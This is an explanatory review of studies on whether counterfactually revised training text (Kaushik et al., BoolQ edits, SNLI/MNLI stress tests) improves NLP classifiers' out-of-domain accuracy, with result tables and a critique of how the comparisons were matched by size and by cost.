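# Whether counterfactually revised training text improves accuracy outside the training domain: the replications

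## What counterfactual revision is and how its benefit is measured

Counterfactually augmented data is training data for text classifiers that combines ordinary labelled examples with human edits of those examples. Each edit changes the correct label with as few changes to the wording as possible. The original text is the *seed example*, and the edited version is the *revised example*. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) proposed the method in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* and paid crowdworkers to do the editing. They hoped that a classifier trained on both versions would stop relying on words that merely happen to accompany a label, and would therefore be more accurate on text from elsewhere. Other researchers have since tested this, with mixed results. Interpreting those results requires knowing which text the researchers tested on and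 which other training set they used for comparison.

### Two tasks and three corpora

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. A film review that complains of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" is negative. The most important corpus here is IMDb, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing.

In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their crowdworkers with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." This caption entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets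 are sitting on a couch" and is neutral with respect to "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The resulting corpus, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs, and almost all of its premises are photo captions. Workers saw the caption without the photo and wrote one hypothesis for each label, so SNLI sentences are short and describe visible scenes.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe the MNLI corpus in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They used much the same procedure but took their premises from ten sources, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The corpus has 433,000 pairs. One premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", which is unlikely to appear as a photo caption. Williams and colleagues call a test pair "matched" if it comes from one of the five sources that also supply MNLI's training data,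 and "mismatched" if it comes from one of the other five. These terms refer to genre, not to whether training sets are the same size.

Many of the experiments on these corpora use one of two neural networks, BERT or RoBERTa. Google researchers pretrained BERT on a large body of unlabelled text. RoBERTa is a version of BERT that Facebook researchers pretrained for longer and on more text. Before either model can do a particular task, it must be fine-tuned, which means trained further on labelled examples of that task. Pretraining still affects the fine-tuned model, so comparing the same two training sets could give different results with BERT and RoBERTa.

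### Spurious correlations

A classifier uses whatever in its training text helps to predict the label, whether or not a human reader would think it relevant. The simplest classifiers give every word a positive or negative weight and add up the weights. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) discusses one such classifier for film reviews, which gave "horror" one of the most negative weights and "romance" one of the most positive, although both words name a genre and express no opinion. This pattern helps with film reviews from the same source but is useless for reviews of kitchen appliances, which have no genre. Words such as "excellent" and "awful" mean the same thing in both kinds of review.

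A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature of the text and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, define robust features as those whose relation to the label stays the same when the data distribution changes, and spurious features as those whose relation may shift.

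The best-known case in SNLI concerns negation. People who have to invent a false caption quickly often just negate something. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, cite a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, which the hypothesis contradicts by saying she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". About 2,500 people wrote for SNLI, and this habit made "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strong indicators of contradiction. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 cases of "nobody is" in the training data, all labelled contradiction. For "no one", 93 per cent of cases have that label. *Negation bias* is the tendency of a model trained on such data to predict contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a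 word such as "no" or "not".

Negation is one of several cues. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, and it labelled 67 per cent of SNLI test pairs correctly, against 34 per cent for always guessing the most common label. They point out that this does not make any individual example wrong. In "The man has no glasses", the word "no" is essential to the meaning. It is a spurious cue only because it appears much more often under one label than under the others across the corpus.

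### How a revision should break the link

Suppose that 100 reviews in a training set contain the word "horror", and that 80 of them are negative. An editor rewrites each negative review as positive and each positive review as negative, changing only what is necessary and leaving "horror" in place. The original and revised reviews together include 200 with "horror", 100 negative and 100 positive, so the word no longer predicts whether a review is positive or negative. The editor does have to remove "awful" to make a review positive, so that word rightly stays linked to negative reviews.

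For sentence pairs, the editor can change either the premise or the hypothesis. The seed pair in the table and the two revisions of its hypothesis come from Kaushik and colleagues. The two premise revisions are invented to complete the set.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | Contradiction |
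| Hypothesis revised | As in the seed | The man wears glasses. | Entailment |
| Hypothesis revised | As in the seed | The man wears bifocals. | Neutral |
| Premise revised (invented) | An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | As in the seed | Entailment |
| Premise revised (invented) | An older man raises his eyebrows in surprise. | As in the seed | Neutral |

With the premise revisions, the hypothesis containing "no" appears once under each label, so a model cannot get the answer from the hypothesis alone and has to use the premise. The hypothesis revisions delete the "no", so if the training set held only these and the seed, "no" would still appear only under contradiction. An editor who turns an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not" would even strengthen the cue. For this reason, Román Jaimes, who has a language model write the revisions, edits only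 premises and keeps every hypothesis fixed. "Keeping everything else fixed" therefore breaks a spurious correlation only when the cue is part of what stays fixed.

Joshi and He make the argument for a linear classifier, and a version with two features shows the mechanism. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, equally often. A relevant feature *r* equals *m·y* plus random noise, and a spurious feature *s* equals *k·y* plus random noise, where *m* and *k* are positive constants. In the seed examples both features rise and fall with the label, so a least-squares fit gives weight to both and cannot separate the relevant feature from the spurious one.

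When every seed is revised, the label becomes −*y*, the editor shifts *r* by −2*my*, which moves its average to that of the opposite class, and *s* stays the same. The average product of *s* and the label is *k* among the seeds. Among the revised examples it is −*k*, because *s* still averages *ky* while the label is now −*y*. The two cancel when seeds and revised examples are pooled in equal numbers. The correlation between *s* and *r* cancels in the same way, so the fit gives *s* a weight of zero. The average product of *r* and the label is *m* in both halves, so *r* keeps a nonzero weight.

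This works only if the editors change every relevant feature. Any relevant feature they leave alone cancels out, as *s* does, and the classifier then treats it as irrelevant. Joshi and He give the example of a sentence about two children eating. If editors only ever change the verb, from "eating" to "drinking", their edits don't train the model to use the number of children, even though changing "two" to "three" would also flip the label. Only experiments can show whether crowdworkers vary their edits enough.

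### Four kinds of test

The easiest test uses held-out text from the same source as the training data, such as SNLI pairs the model has not seen. This text still contains all the old cues, so relying on them improves accuracy, and a method that stops the model from relying on them may well lower its score.

Researchers can also test on held-out revised text, which the same kind of editors make from test examples. A model that relies on the word "horror" will do badly on it. But a model trained on revised examples also has the advantage of having learned how these editors flip labels, and a high score could come from that rather than from less reliance on spurious cues.

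An *out-of-domain test* keeps the task and changes the source of the text. A classifier trained on IMDb might be tested on product reviews or tweets, and one trained on SNLI is usually tested on MNLI. This kind of test bears most directly on the claim that revision helps outside the training domain. MNLI is an imperfect example, however, because crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses under nearly the same instructions as SNLI's. The classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone still got about 53 per cent of MNLI right, while always choosing the most common label would get 35 per cent. Negation words point to contradiction in MNLI too, so a model with negation bias loses less accuracy there than it would on data without that pattern.

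That is one reason for using *stress tests*, which are built so that a model fails if it relies on a particular cue. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) made a negation set by adding "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development data. One hypothesis becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The added phrase is always true, so the correct label doesn't change, but the hypothesis now contains a "not", and a model with negation bias will tend to predict contradiction. Other sets add "and true is true" once to the hypothesis or five times to the premise. There are also sets that test antonyms, arithmetic and tolerance of spelling errors.

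The negation set consists of altered MNLI pairs, so a model trained on SNLI is tested on both unfamiliar text and a misleading "not". Either could lower its score, so the sensible baseline is the same model's accuracy on MNLI without the added words.

### Three comparisons

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled film reviews and pays editors to revise each one once. It can compare the augmented set of 2,000 with three alternatives. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) applied a similar method to yes/no questions in *More Bang for Your Buck*, and their prices can stand in for the cost of the work here. They put an edited question at $0.20 and guessed that writing a new one would typically cost about $0.60.

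| Training set | Total examples | Independent source texts | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seeds + 1,000 edits | 2,000 | 1,000 | The augmented set |
| 1,000 seeds | 1,000 | 1,000 | Rival in the additive comparison |
| 2,000 independent reviews | 2,000 | 2,000 | Rival in the matched-size comparison |
| 1,000 seeds + 333 new reviews | 1,333 | 1,333 | Rival in the matched-cost comparison |

In the *additive comparison*, the team compares a classifier trained on the augmented data with one trained on the seeds alone. This shows whether the edits help at all, which is what the team needs to know if no more reviews exist, as may happen in a language with few speakers online. It does not show why the edits help, because doubling a small training set usually improves a classifier whatever the new half contains.

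The *matched-size comparison* controls for the amount of training data by training the rival classifier on 2,000 ordinary reviews. It tests whether adding an edited review improves accuracy more than adding a new ordinary one. If the two classifiers score the same, the edits helped only as much as any other 1,000 examples would have.

In the *matched-cost comparison*, the rival includes as many new examples as the price of the edits would buy. At the borrowed prices, 1,000 edits cost $200, which would buy 333 new reviews. The rival's size depends on the price of an edit divided by the price of a new example, which Khashabi and colleagues call the cost ratio *r*. If a training set has *C* seeds and each seed forms a cluster of *c* examples with its edits, the budget, counted in new examples, is *b* = *C*(1 + (*c* − 1)*r*). With *C* = 1,000, *c* = 2 and *r* = 1/3, this gives the 1,333 in the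 table. If edits cost as much as new examples, *r* is 1 and the matched-cost rival is the same as the matched-size one. If edits cost more, the rival is larger than the augmented set.

The three outcomes can differ without contradicting each other. Training on augmented data might give higher accuracy than training on the seeds alone, lower accuracy than training on 2,000 independent reviews, and still higher accuracy than training on the 1,333 reviews that the same money would have bought. A statement that revision "helps" or "does not help" therefore means little unless the reader knows which comparison was made.

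Training sets matched for size can still differ in how many source texts they draw on. Both sets hold 2,000 examples, but the augmented one comes from only 1,000 separate reviews, half as many as the other, so it covers fewer films, authors and phrasings. The gap widens when each seed gets several edits. When Khashabi and colleagues held the total at 3,700 questions and let each cluster, a seed question with its edits, grow to four, the number of clusters fell from 3,700 to 951. If the augmented set only matches the other set's accuracy, a loss from narrower source material may be offsetting a gain from breaking spurious links. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the augmented set with one in which editors reword the same 1,000 reviews without changing the verdict, because both sets would then have the same total and the same number of source texts.

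## The original experiments of 2019 and what they compared

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 97 per cent. 713 people took part, and the final datasets contain work by 518 of them.

Each editor saw a text, its current label and a new label, and had to revise the text so that it was coherent and the new label described it accurately, without making unnecessary changes. Anyone can check the first two requirements by reading the revised text. The third is harder to check because it depends on what other revisions the editor could have made, but the method relies on it to keep editors from changing words such as "horror".

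### Collecting the revisions

The film reviews came from the training half of IMDb. To keep the editing manageable, the researchers dropped the longest fifth and drew 2,500 of the remaining 20,000 at random, half of them positive and half negative. Two editors revised each review. Over four weeks, the researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2 per cent, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers picked one revision at random. They then set aside 245 reviews for tuning the classifiers and 488 for testing, which left 1,707 for training. Together with their revisions, these made an augmented training set of 3,414 reviews.

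Editors reversed a review's verdict in many ways. Some swapped adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put scare quotes around praise to make it sarcastic, or turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic". Because two people had revised each review, Kaushik and colleagues could measure how far they agreed on what to change. Of all the positions in the original that either editor had changed, both had changed 25.5 per cent. This share fell from 41.6 per cent for reviews of up to 50 words to 16.2 per cent for the longest ones. So a review has no single minimal edit, and which words stay fixed depends a good deal on who edits it. This slightly eases Joshi and He's worry about editors who always change the same thing, although the final dataset keeps only one editor's version of each review.

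For natural language inference, the researchers sampled 1,750 training pairs, 250 validation pairs and 500 test pairs from SNLI, with the three labels equally common. In one task, editors kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the two labels the pair did not have. In a second task, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise in the same way, which gave each original pair four revisions in total.

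These revisions went through a stricter check than the reviews did. Three workers who had not done the editing judged whether the new label fitted each pair. The researchers accepted unanimous decisions and examined the remaining pairs themselves. They kept a seed only if it had valid revisions of both sentences for both new labels, which removed about 9 per cent of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), a paper on training with the same data, lists 1,666 seed pairs and 6,664 revised pairs for training (8,330 in total), and 400 seed pairs and 1,600 revised pairs for testing.

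Workers were paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and the whole study cost $10,778.14. In pilot tests, they took about five minutes to revise a review and about four to revise a sentence, so they earned about $7.80 and $9.75 an hour. Kaushik and colleagues took the ordinary examples in their comparisons from IMDb and SNLI, which already existed. They give no price for a new ordinary example and did not compare revised and ordinary examples at equal cost.

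### Sentiment: 3.4k against 3.4k

The researchers trained several kinds of classifier. Support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers use weighted word counts and ignore word order. A Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes text word by word in both directions, and theirs was not pretrained. They also used BERT and an older pretrained model, ELMo, which represents each word according to the sentence around it.

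For each classifier, the 2019 experiments compared the augmented set of 3.4k reviews with the same number of unedited IMDb reviews. BERT's accuracies were as follows, in per cent.

| Test text | Trained on originals + revisions (3.4k) | Trained on originals only (3.4k) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original reviews | 88.5 | 90.2 | −1.7 |
| IMDb, revised reviews | 95.1 | 86.1 | +9.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 85.1 | 80.0 | +5.1 |
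| Twitter messages | 82.9 | 79.3 | +3.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 89.4 | 85.3 | +4.1 |

Only the last three rows (Amazon, Twitter and Yelp) are out-of-domain tests. When Kaushik and colleagues first posted the paper in September 2019, it reported results only on original and revised IMDb text. They added the out-of-domain tests in the revised version of February 2020.

The training sets compared in those rows were the same size, so more training data cannot explain the gains. The Bi-LSTM gained much more than BERT did. ELMo did not gain on Amazon, where it scored 78.4 with the augmented data and 79.1 with the originals. The three test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier that tended to predict the more common label could have scored well on them. Kaushik and colleagues later repeated the comparison on balanced sets, and BERT still did better with the augmented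 data on all three.

The Bi-LSTM probably gained more because it had relied more on spurious patterns. After training on about 3,400 original reviews, it classified only 59.6 per cent of the revised reviews correctly, compared with 86.1 per cent for BERT and 50 per cent for guessing. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT may have benefited from pretraining on a larger body of text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. If so, the benefit of revision should shrink as pretraining improves.

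On original IMDb reviews, BERT's accuracy was 1.7 points lower with the augmented data, and the researchers comment that there "may be a price to pay" for breaking the reliance on spurious associations. The evidence for this is weak. The drop amounts to about eight of the 488 test reviews, and the standard error of a single accuracy near 90 per cent is 1.4 points on a test set of that size. The support vector machine also did worse, by 1.4 points, but naive Bayes gained 3.7 points and the Bi-LSTM gained 1.1.

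The additive comparison is more favorable to revision on the same text. BERT scored 87.4 on original reviews when trained on only the 1,707 seeds. Adding their revisions raised its accuracy by 1.1 points, while adding the same number of ordinary reviews raised it by 2.8. The first gain alone suggests that revision helps on ordinary film reviews, but adding ordinary reviews helped more.

The ranking reverses on revised reviews. Adding the 1,707 revisions raised BERT's accuracy from 82.2 to 95.1, while adding about 17,000 ordinary reviews instead raised it only to 88.3. The effect is larger for the word-count classifiers. The support vector machine scored 54.3 on revised text, barely above chance, when trained on about 3,400 original reviews, and 87.3 when trained on the augmented set.

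The researchers also tested whether the text that editors left alone helps to predict the label. They deleted the edited passages from the 1,707 training reviews, trained models on what remained and tested them on complete original reviews. The support vector machine reached 57.8 per cent accuracy and the Bi-LSTM 60.2, so the remaining text does help, although BERT scored 49.2 and learned nothing usable from it. Genre words would account for some of this signal. But since two editors seldom changed the same words, some of the remaining text must also be text that another editor would have changed, so it would be wrong to treat all of the signal as spurious.

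### Inference: 8.3k against 8.3k

For natural language inference, the researchers fine-tuned BERT separately on the augmented set, 8.3k pairs sampled from SNLI, the seeds alone, and the full SNLI training set of about 500k pairs.

| Test pairs | Seeds only (1.67k) | Seeds + revisions (8.3k) | Ordinary SNLI pairs (8.3k) | Full SNLI (500k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original | 72.2 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 90.4 |
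| Revised premise | 39.7 | 64.6 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| Revised hypothesis | 59.5 | 69.6 | 66.1 | 74.3 |
| All revised pairs | 49.6 | 67.1 | 55.4 | 64.3 |

On original SNLI pairs, training on the augmented data gave 73.5% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the same total number of ordinary pairs. Here too, the loss is not visible when the augmented data is compared only with the seeds, because adding 6,664 revisions to the seeds raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding the same number of ordinary pairs raised it by 5.6. If these scores come from the 400 seed pairs in the test split, each has a standard error of about two points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

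On revised pairs, BERT scored 67.1 when trained on the augmented data and 55.4 when trained on ordinary pairs. It also did better with the augmented data than with the full SNLI set, which is sixty times as large. The lead over ordinary pairs came almost entirely from pairs with a revised premise, where it was 20 points. On pairs with a revised hypothesis, the lead was only 3.5 points, small enough to be chance with 800 test pairs, and BERT did better with the full SNLI set than with either the augmented data or ordinary pairs.

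The structure of the revised-premise pairs explains most of this. Each pair keeps a hypothesis that a crowdworker wrote for a different label, so any cue in the hypothesis now points to the wrong label. A model that takes the "no" in "The man has no glasses" as a sign of contradiction will get both premise revisions wrong.

### The hypothesis-only test

To measure how well hypotheses alone predict the label, the researchers trained a Bi-LSTM on hypotheses without their premises, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with a simpler classifier. Its accuracy on the original test pairs was 69.0 per cent after training on the full SNLI set, 60.2 per cent after training on 8.3k ordinary pairs, and 44.0 per cent after training on the augmented set of 8.3k pairs. Always choosing the most common label would give 34.7 per cent. Kaushik and colleagues contrast 69 with 44 in their text, but those figures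 come from training sets of very different sizes. With training sets of the same size, accuracy still fell substantially, from 60.2 to 44.0 per cent.

The fall occurs because a seed and its two premise revisions share one hypothesis but have three different labels, so a model given only the hypothesis can learn nothing from them. These make up 4,998 of the 8,330 pairs in the training set.

The other 3,332 pairs have rewritten hypotheses, each with a single label, so the model can still learn any cue that the editors put into them. This probably explains why accuracy fell only to 44.0 and not to 34.7.

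Kaushik and colleagues instead attribute the remaining advantage mainly to the original pairs, because the model's accuracy dropped to 32.4 when they trained it on the revisions alone. But without the originals, the seed hypotheses appear only with the two labels they did not have in SNLI, so the model learns the reverse of SNLI's cues and does badly on SNLI. Putting the originals back cancels this reversal, and the seed hypotheses then favour no label.

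Two more results point to the rewritten hypotheses. The model trained on the augmented set scored 43.2 on test pairs with a revised hypothesis, almost the same as on original pairs, which suggests that the same cues work in both. The researchers also listed the ten words that editors inserted most often for each change of label, and "no" appeared only on the lists for changing entailment to contradiction and neutral to contradiction. The editors shared this habit with the people who wrote SNLI, so the augmented data still contains some of the negation cue it was meant to remove.

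The hypothesis-only results also show how severe a test the revised premises are. The model trained on full SNLI scored 15.4 per cent on them, less than half of what guessing would give. Each seed hypothesis appears twice in that test, once with each of the two labels it did not originally have. A model that sees only the hypothesis is therefore wrong both times if it predicts the original label, and right once if it predicts either of the others. If its accuracy on the original pairs is *a*, its accuracy on the revised-premise pairs should therefore be (1 − *a*)/2. The full-SNLI model scored 69.0 per cent on the original pairs, so the formula gives 15.5 per cent, close to the observed 15.4. For the model trained on 8.3k ordinary pairs, it gives 19.9 per cent, and the observed figure was 20.5.

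BERT takes both sentences as input, so this formula doesn't strictly apply to it, but it loses accuracy in the same way to the extent that it relies on the hypothesis. Its 20-point gain on revised premises is therefore good evidence that training on the augmented data made it rely on the hypothesis less. The gain is a poor guide to accuracy on naturally collected corpora, because no such corpus has a misleading cue in every pair, and in MNLI the cue often still predicts the correct label.

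### What the study controlled

Kaushik and colleagues matched the number of training examples in both tasks but not the number of independent source texts. The augmented reviews come from 1,707 originals and the comparison set from 3,414, a ratio of one to two. For inference, the augmented sentence pairs come from 1,666 originals and the comparison set from about 8,330, a ratio of one to five. The narrower source material alone could lower accuracy on SNLI, and the experiments include no set of reworded examples with unchanged labels to isolate this effect.

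The paper gives a single accuracy for each classifier and training set, without repeated runs or error bars. Fine-tuning BERT twice on the same few thousand examples can produce noticeably different models, and the result also depends on which ordinary examples the researchers drew. The agreement between Amazon, Twitter and Yelp is limited evidence, because one lucky training run would raise the scores on all three. The gains across different kinds of classifier are stronger evidence, because each classifier was trained separately.

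The revised test examples also came from the same pool of editors, following the same instructions, as the revised training examples. Kaushik and colleagues worried that a classifier might learn to recognise edited text and treat it differently, so they trained models to tell original from revised text. BERT was right 77.3 per cent of the time on reviews, where guessing would give 50 per cent, so the edited reviews had a recognisable style. On sentence pairs it was at most about three percentage points more accurate than always choosing "revised", so the edited pairs had little recognisable style.

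Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, measured how much that style contributes for reviews. He kept the 1.7k revisions in the training set but replaced the reviews they were made from with 1.7k other IMDb reviews. The resulting set has the same size and share of edited text as the augmented one, but never includes both a review and its revision. Using a network built on top of BERT, he first reproduced the large gain on revised reviews from training on the augmented set instead of original reviews alone. The difference between the augmented set and his unpaired one was "rather more modest". Much of the gain on revised reviews therefore comes from having seen edited text, and a smaller part from seeing both versions of the same review. The result does not rule out that the edits weaken spurious links, because the unpaired set still contains revisions in which "horror"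 goes with the opposite verdict, but it does show that a high score on revised reviews is weak evidence that pairing helps.

For sentiment, the three outside corpora avoid this problem because the editors wrote none of that text. Kaushik and colleagues ran no such test for inference. Their published abstract could suggest otherwise, since it describes classifiers trained on the combined data as "just shy of those specialized to either domain". The two domains are original and revised text, and for inference both come from SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues did use MNLI in their follow-up, but to measure the effect of replacing parts of ordinary SNLI training pairs with random words, and they trained no inference model on the revisions there. In 2020 Huang, Liu and Bowman used the revised SNLI pairs to run the missing test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization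 Than Unaugmented Data*.

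## Fixing the annotation budget: question answering and entailment studies of 2020

Huang and colleagues drew on two studies from April 2020 that compared ways of spending a fixed annotation budget. Khashabi and colleagues asked how cheap edits must be for a budget spent on them to improve a model more than the same budget spent on new examples. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting Entailment Data for Pretraining*, had annotators write some sentence pairs from scratch and produce others by editing, and recorded how long each took.

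### Editing yes/no questions

Khashabi and colleagues started from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a passage containing the answer. Crowdworkers who saw a question, its passage and its answer changed the question so that the answer flipped. They could add or remove at most four words, and they left the passage unchanged. One seed question is "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?", and the answer is no. The answer becomes yes if the question asks whether there was a season 3 or whether there will be "no season 4".

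The workers also had to keep producing versions of a seed question until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had little confidence in the correct answer, even if it still chose that answer. Three people then answered each edited question. The researchers dropped the question if there was no consistent majority, or if most said the passage did not settle it. In a second round, annotators answered each surviving question without seeing its other versions.

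The final label came from these answers rather than the editor's intended label, so some edited questions have the same answer as their seed. The dataset is therefore not strictly counterfactually augmented data, in which every edit changes the label. The finished set has 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each containing a seed and its edits. The training portion has 9,727 questions in 2,408 clusters.

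Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, the bigger of the model's two standard sizes, on samples of this set. They drew five random samples for every setting and averaged the results, which makes their main comparisons less vulnerable to one lucky draw than those of Kaushik and colleagues. They used three test sets:

- BoolQ's own test questions, which show whether the model still does well on the original task.
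- 339 BoolQ questions that experts had edited for a different project. These experts did not follow the crowdworkers' habits.
- 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension set with passages from other sources. This is the only out-of-domain test of the three.

The last two test sets are small. At an accuracy of about 75 per cent, the standard error is 2.7 points on 260 questions and 2.4 points on 339. Averaging over five training samples does not reduce this error, because all five models answer the same questions.

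### What a fixed budget buys

Each cluster contains one seed question and *c* − 1 edits of it. If a new question costs 1 and an edit costs *r* (the cost ratio), then *C* clusters cost *b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)*C*, the same as *b* new questions.

Dividing the budget by the price of a cluster gives the number of clusters it buys, and multiplying that by the cluster size, *c*, gives the number of questions. The results for a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four are below.

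| Cost ratio *r* | Price of one cluster | Clusters | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.80 | 536 | about 2,140 |
| 0.33 | 1.99 | 754 | about 3,015 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1,154 | about 4,615 |

The comparison training set always has 1,500 separate questions, whatever an edit costs. Cheaper edits make the edited set larger, but it still draws on fewer questions. Even when an edit costs a tenth as much as a new question, the edited set covers 1,154 source questions.

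### Results at equal size and at equal cost

Khashabi and colleagues held the training set at 3,700 questions, which also keeps the cost equal if a perturbed question costs as much as a new one. Enlarging the clusters from one question to four then made no difference on two of the three test sets. In an earlier version of the paper, *Natural Perturbation for Robust Question Answering* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020), they reported that it made no difference to model quality and did not mention an exception.

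The contents of the one-question clusters are less clear. There were 3,700 of them but only 2,408 clusters in the training portion, so some must have come from elsewhere. Khashabi and colleagues describe them as equivalent to ordinary BoolQ data but do not say that the single question was always the unedited seed. If some were edits, the experiment compared many source questions with few, and only partly compared unedited questions with edited ones.

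In a second experiment they fixed the number of clusters at 1,000 and treated edits as free, so the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 questions. Accuracy rose with every edit added, most clearly on the expert-edited questions and on BoolQ itself. In this additive comparison, the larger training set alone could explain the rise.

The third experiment fixed the budget at 1,500 and varied the cost ratio. Clusters of four gave better models than separate questions when the ratio was about 0.6 or lower. The size of the gain at 0.6 is uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives 4.5 per cent on MultiRC and 9 per cent on the expert-edited questions, while the caption to the relevant graph gives 3 to 5 per cent. A gain of 4.5 percentage points on MultiRC would be about 12 questions out of 260. At a ratio of 0.33, Khashabi and colleagues estimate gains of about 5 per cent on MultiRC and 10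 per cent on the expert-edited questions.

At a cost ratio of 0.6, the edited set has 43 per cent more questions than the set of separate questions, and at 0.33 it has twice as many. Since edits did no better than separate questions when the totals were equal, the gain most likely comes from the extra data. The experiments therefore support using edits as a cheap way to enlarge a training set, but they provide little evidence that a model learns something about spurious cues from an edit that it would not learn from an ordinary question.

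Khashabi and colleagues tried to generate rewordings automatically, which could have served as the label-preserving control that Kaushik and colleagues lacked. Their paraphrasing system turned the question about season 4 into near-copies such as "Is there gonna be a season four of da vinci demons?", and training on such questions did not usefully improve accuracy. This suggests that the human edits contributed more than repetition. But the paraphrases varied very little, and the paper reports no scores for them, so they are a poor substitute for human rewordings that keep the answer.

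### "Competitive" or worse?

Khashabi and colleagues conclude that even when an edit costs as much as a new question, models trained on edits "remain competitive on all our evaluation sets". They add that a team with few real examples could do as well by editing them as it would with many more real examples. Huang and colleagues read the same paper less favourably. They write in their introduction that, at equal size and cost, unedited data performs better than a half-and-half mixture of originals and edits. Later they describe the results for edited data more cautiously, as "similar to worse".

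The experiment with 3,700 questions supports the word "similar" on two test sets. Both summaries leave out a larger comparison in the appendix to the BoolQ paper, in which Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on the whole edited set, the original BoolQ training set, and the two combined. The original set has about 9,400 questions and the edited set has 9,727, so the comparison between those two is very nearly matched in size. Accuracies are in per cent.

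| Test questions | Most common answer | Original BoolQ | Edited set | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.2 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| MultiRC | 63.4 | 76.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, edited by experts | 50.7 | 71.1 | 69.3 | 76.4 |
| BoolQ, edited by crowdworkers | 53.2 | 68.7 | 78.4 | 81.1 |

The model trained on original questions did better on all three test sets used in the main experiments. Its 7.5-point lead on BoolQ is too large to be chance, since that test set has more than 3,000 questions. Its 6.2-point lead on MultiRC amounts to 16 questions, and its 1.8-point lead on the expert-edited set to only 6. Huang and colleagues' phrase "similar to worse" fits these results best. "Competitive" is fair for the smaller training sets but hard to defend for the full ones.

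One possible reason for the difference is that source variety matters more as a training set grows. The full edited set comes from 2,408 seeds and the original one from about four times as many questions. Joshi and He later followed the BoolQ comparison across a range of training-set sizes. The workers also kept editing the questions to make them hard for RoBERTa, so a model trained on them may be less well prepared for ordinary questions.

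Training on the edited set raised accuracy on test questions edited by crowdworkers by 9.7 points over training on original BoolQ, but slightly lowered it on those edited by experts. Some of this gain was to be expected, since the crowdworkers had looked for questions on which a BoolQ-trained model had low confidence. But a model that had learned to read questions more carefully should have improved on the experts' edits too. Khashabi and colleagues argue from the expert-edited set that their models had learned more than the patterns of the crowdworkers' edits. Their figures for training sets of equal size do not support this. They are consistent with Schmaltz's finding for film reviews that much of the gain on revised text comes from training on similar edits.

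Training on both sets together gave the best results on MultiRC and on both kinds of edited question. On MultiRC, the gain over original BoolQ alone was 2.3 points, or six questions. The combined set is about twice as large as either of the others, and the paper doesn't compare it with an equally large set of unedited questions. A team that already has all of BoolQ and can't get more ordinary questions still has a reason to buy edits.

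### Editing as a way to write entailment pairs

Bowman and colleagues instead wanted to find out how best to collect natural language inference data for pretraining. Training a model on such data before fine-tuning it for another task often improves its performance on that task. They used 19 professional annotators in the United States and took their premises from Wikipedia.

In the baseline method, taken from MNLI, annotators wrote the three hypotheses in empty boxes. In the first of two editing methods, each box contained a copy of the premise, which the annotator changed to fit the label. In the second, the boxes contained a different Wikipedia sentence on a similar subject. Two other methods involved no editing. One used a whole paragraph as the premise, and the other asked for sentences that were true of one premise but not of a similar one, or false of one but not of the other. Each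 method produced 8,500 training pairs, so all comparisons between them use equal amounts of training data.

Unlike in counterfactual revision, annotators using these editing methods had no labelled pair to start from, did not have to keep their changes small and could delete the supplied text. But Bowman and colleagues hoped that pre-filled boxes would keep the three hypotheses similar and so weaken the cues that reveal the labels. They cite Kaushik and colleagues as the model for this.

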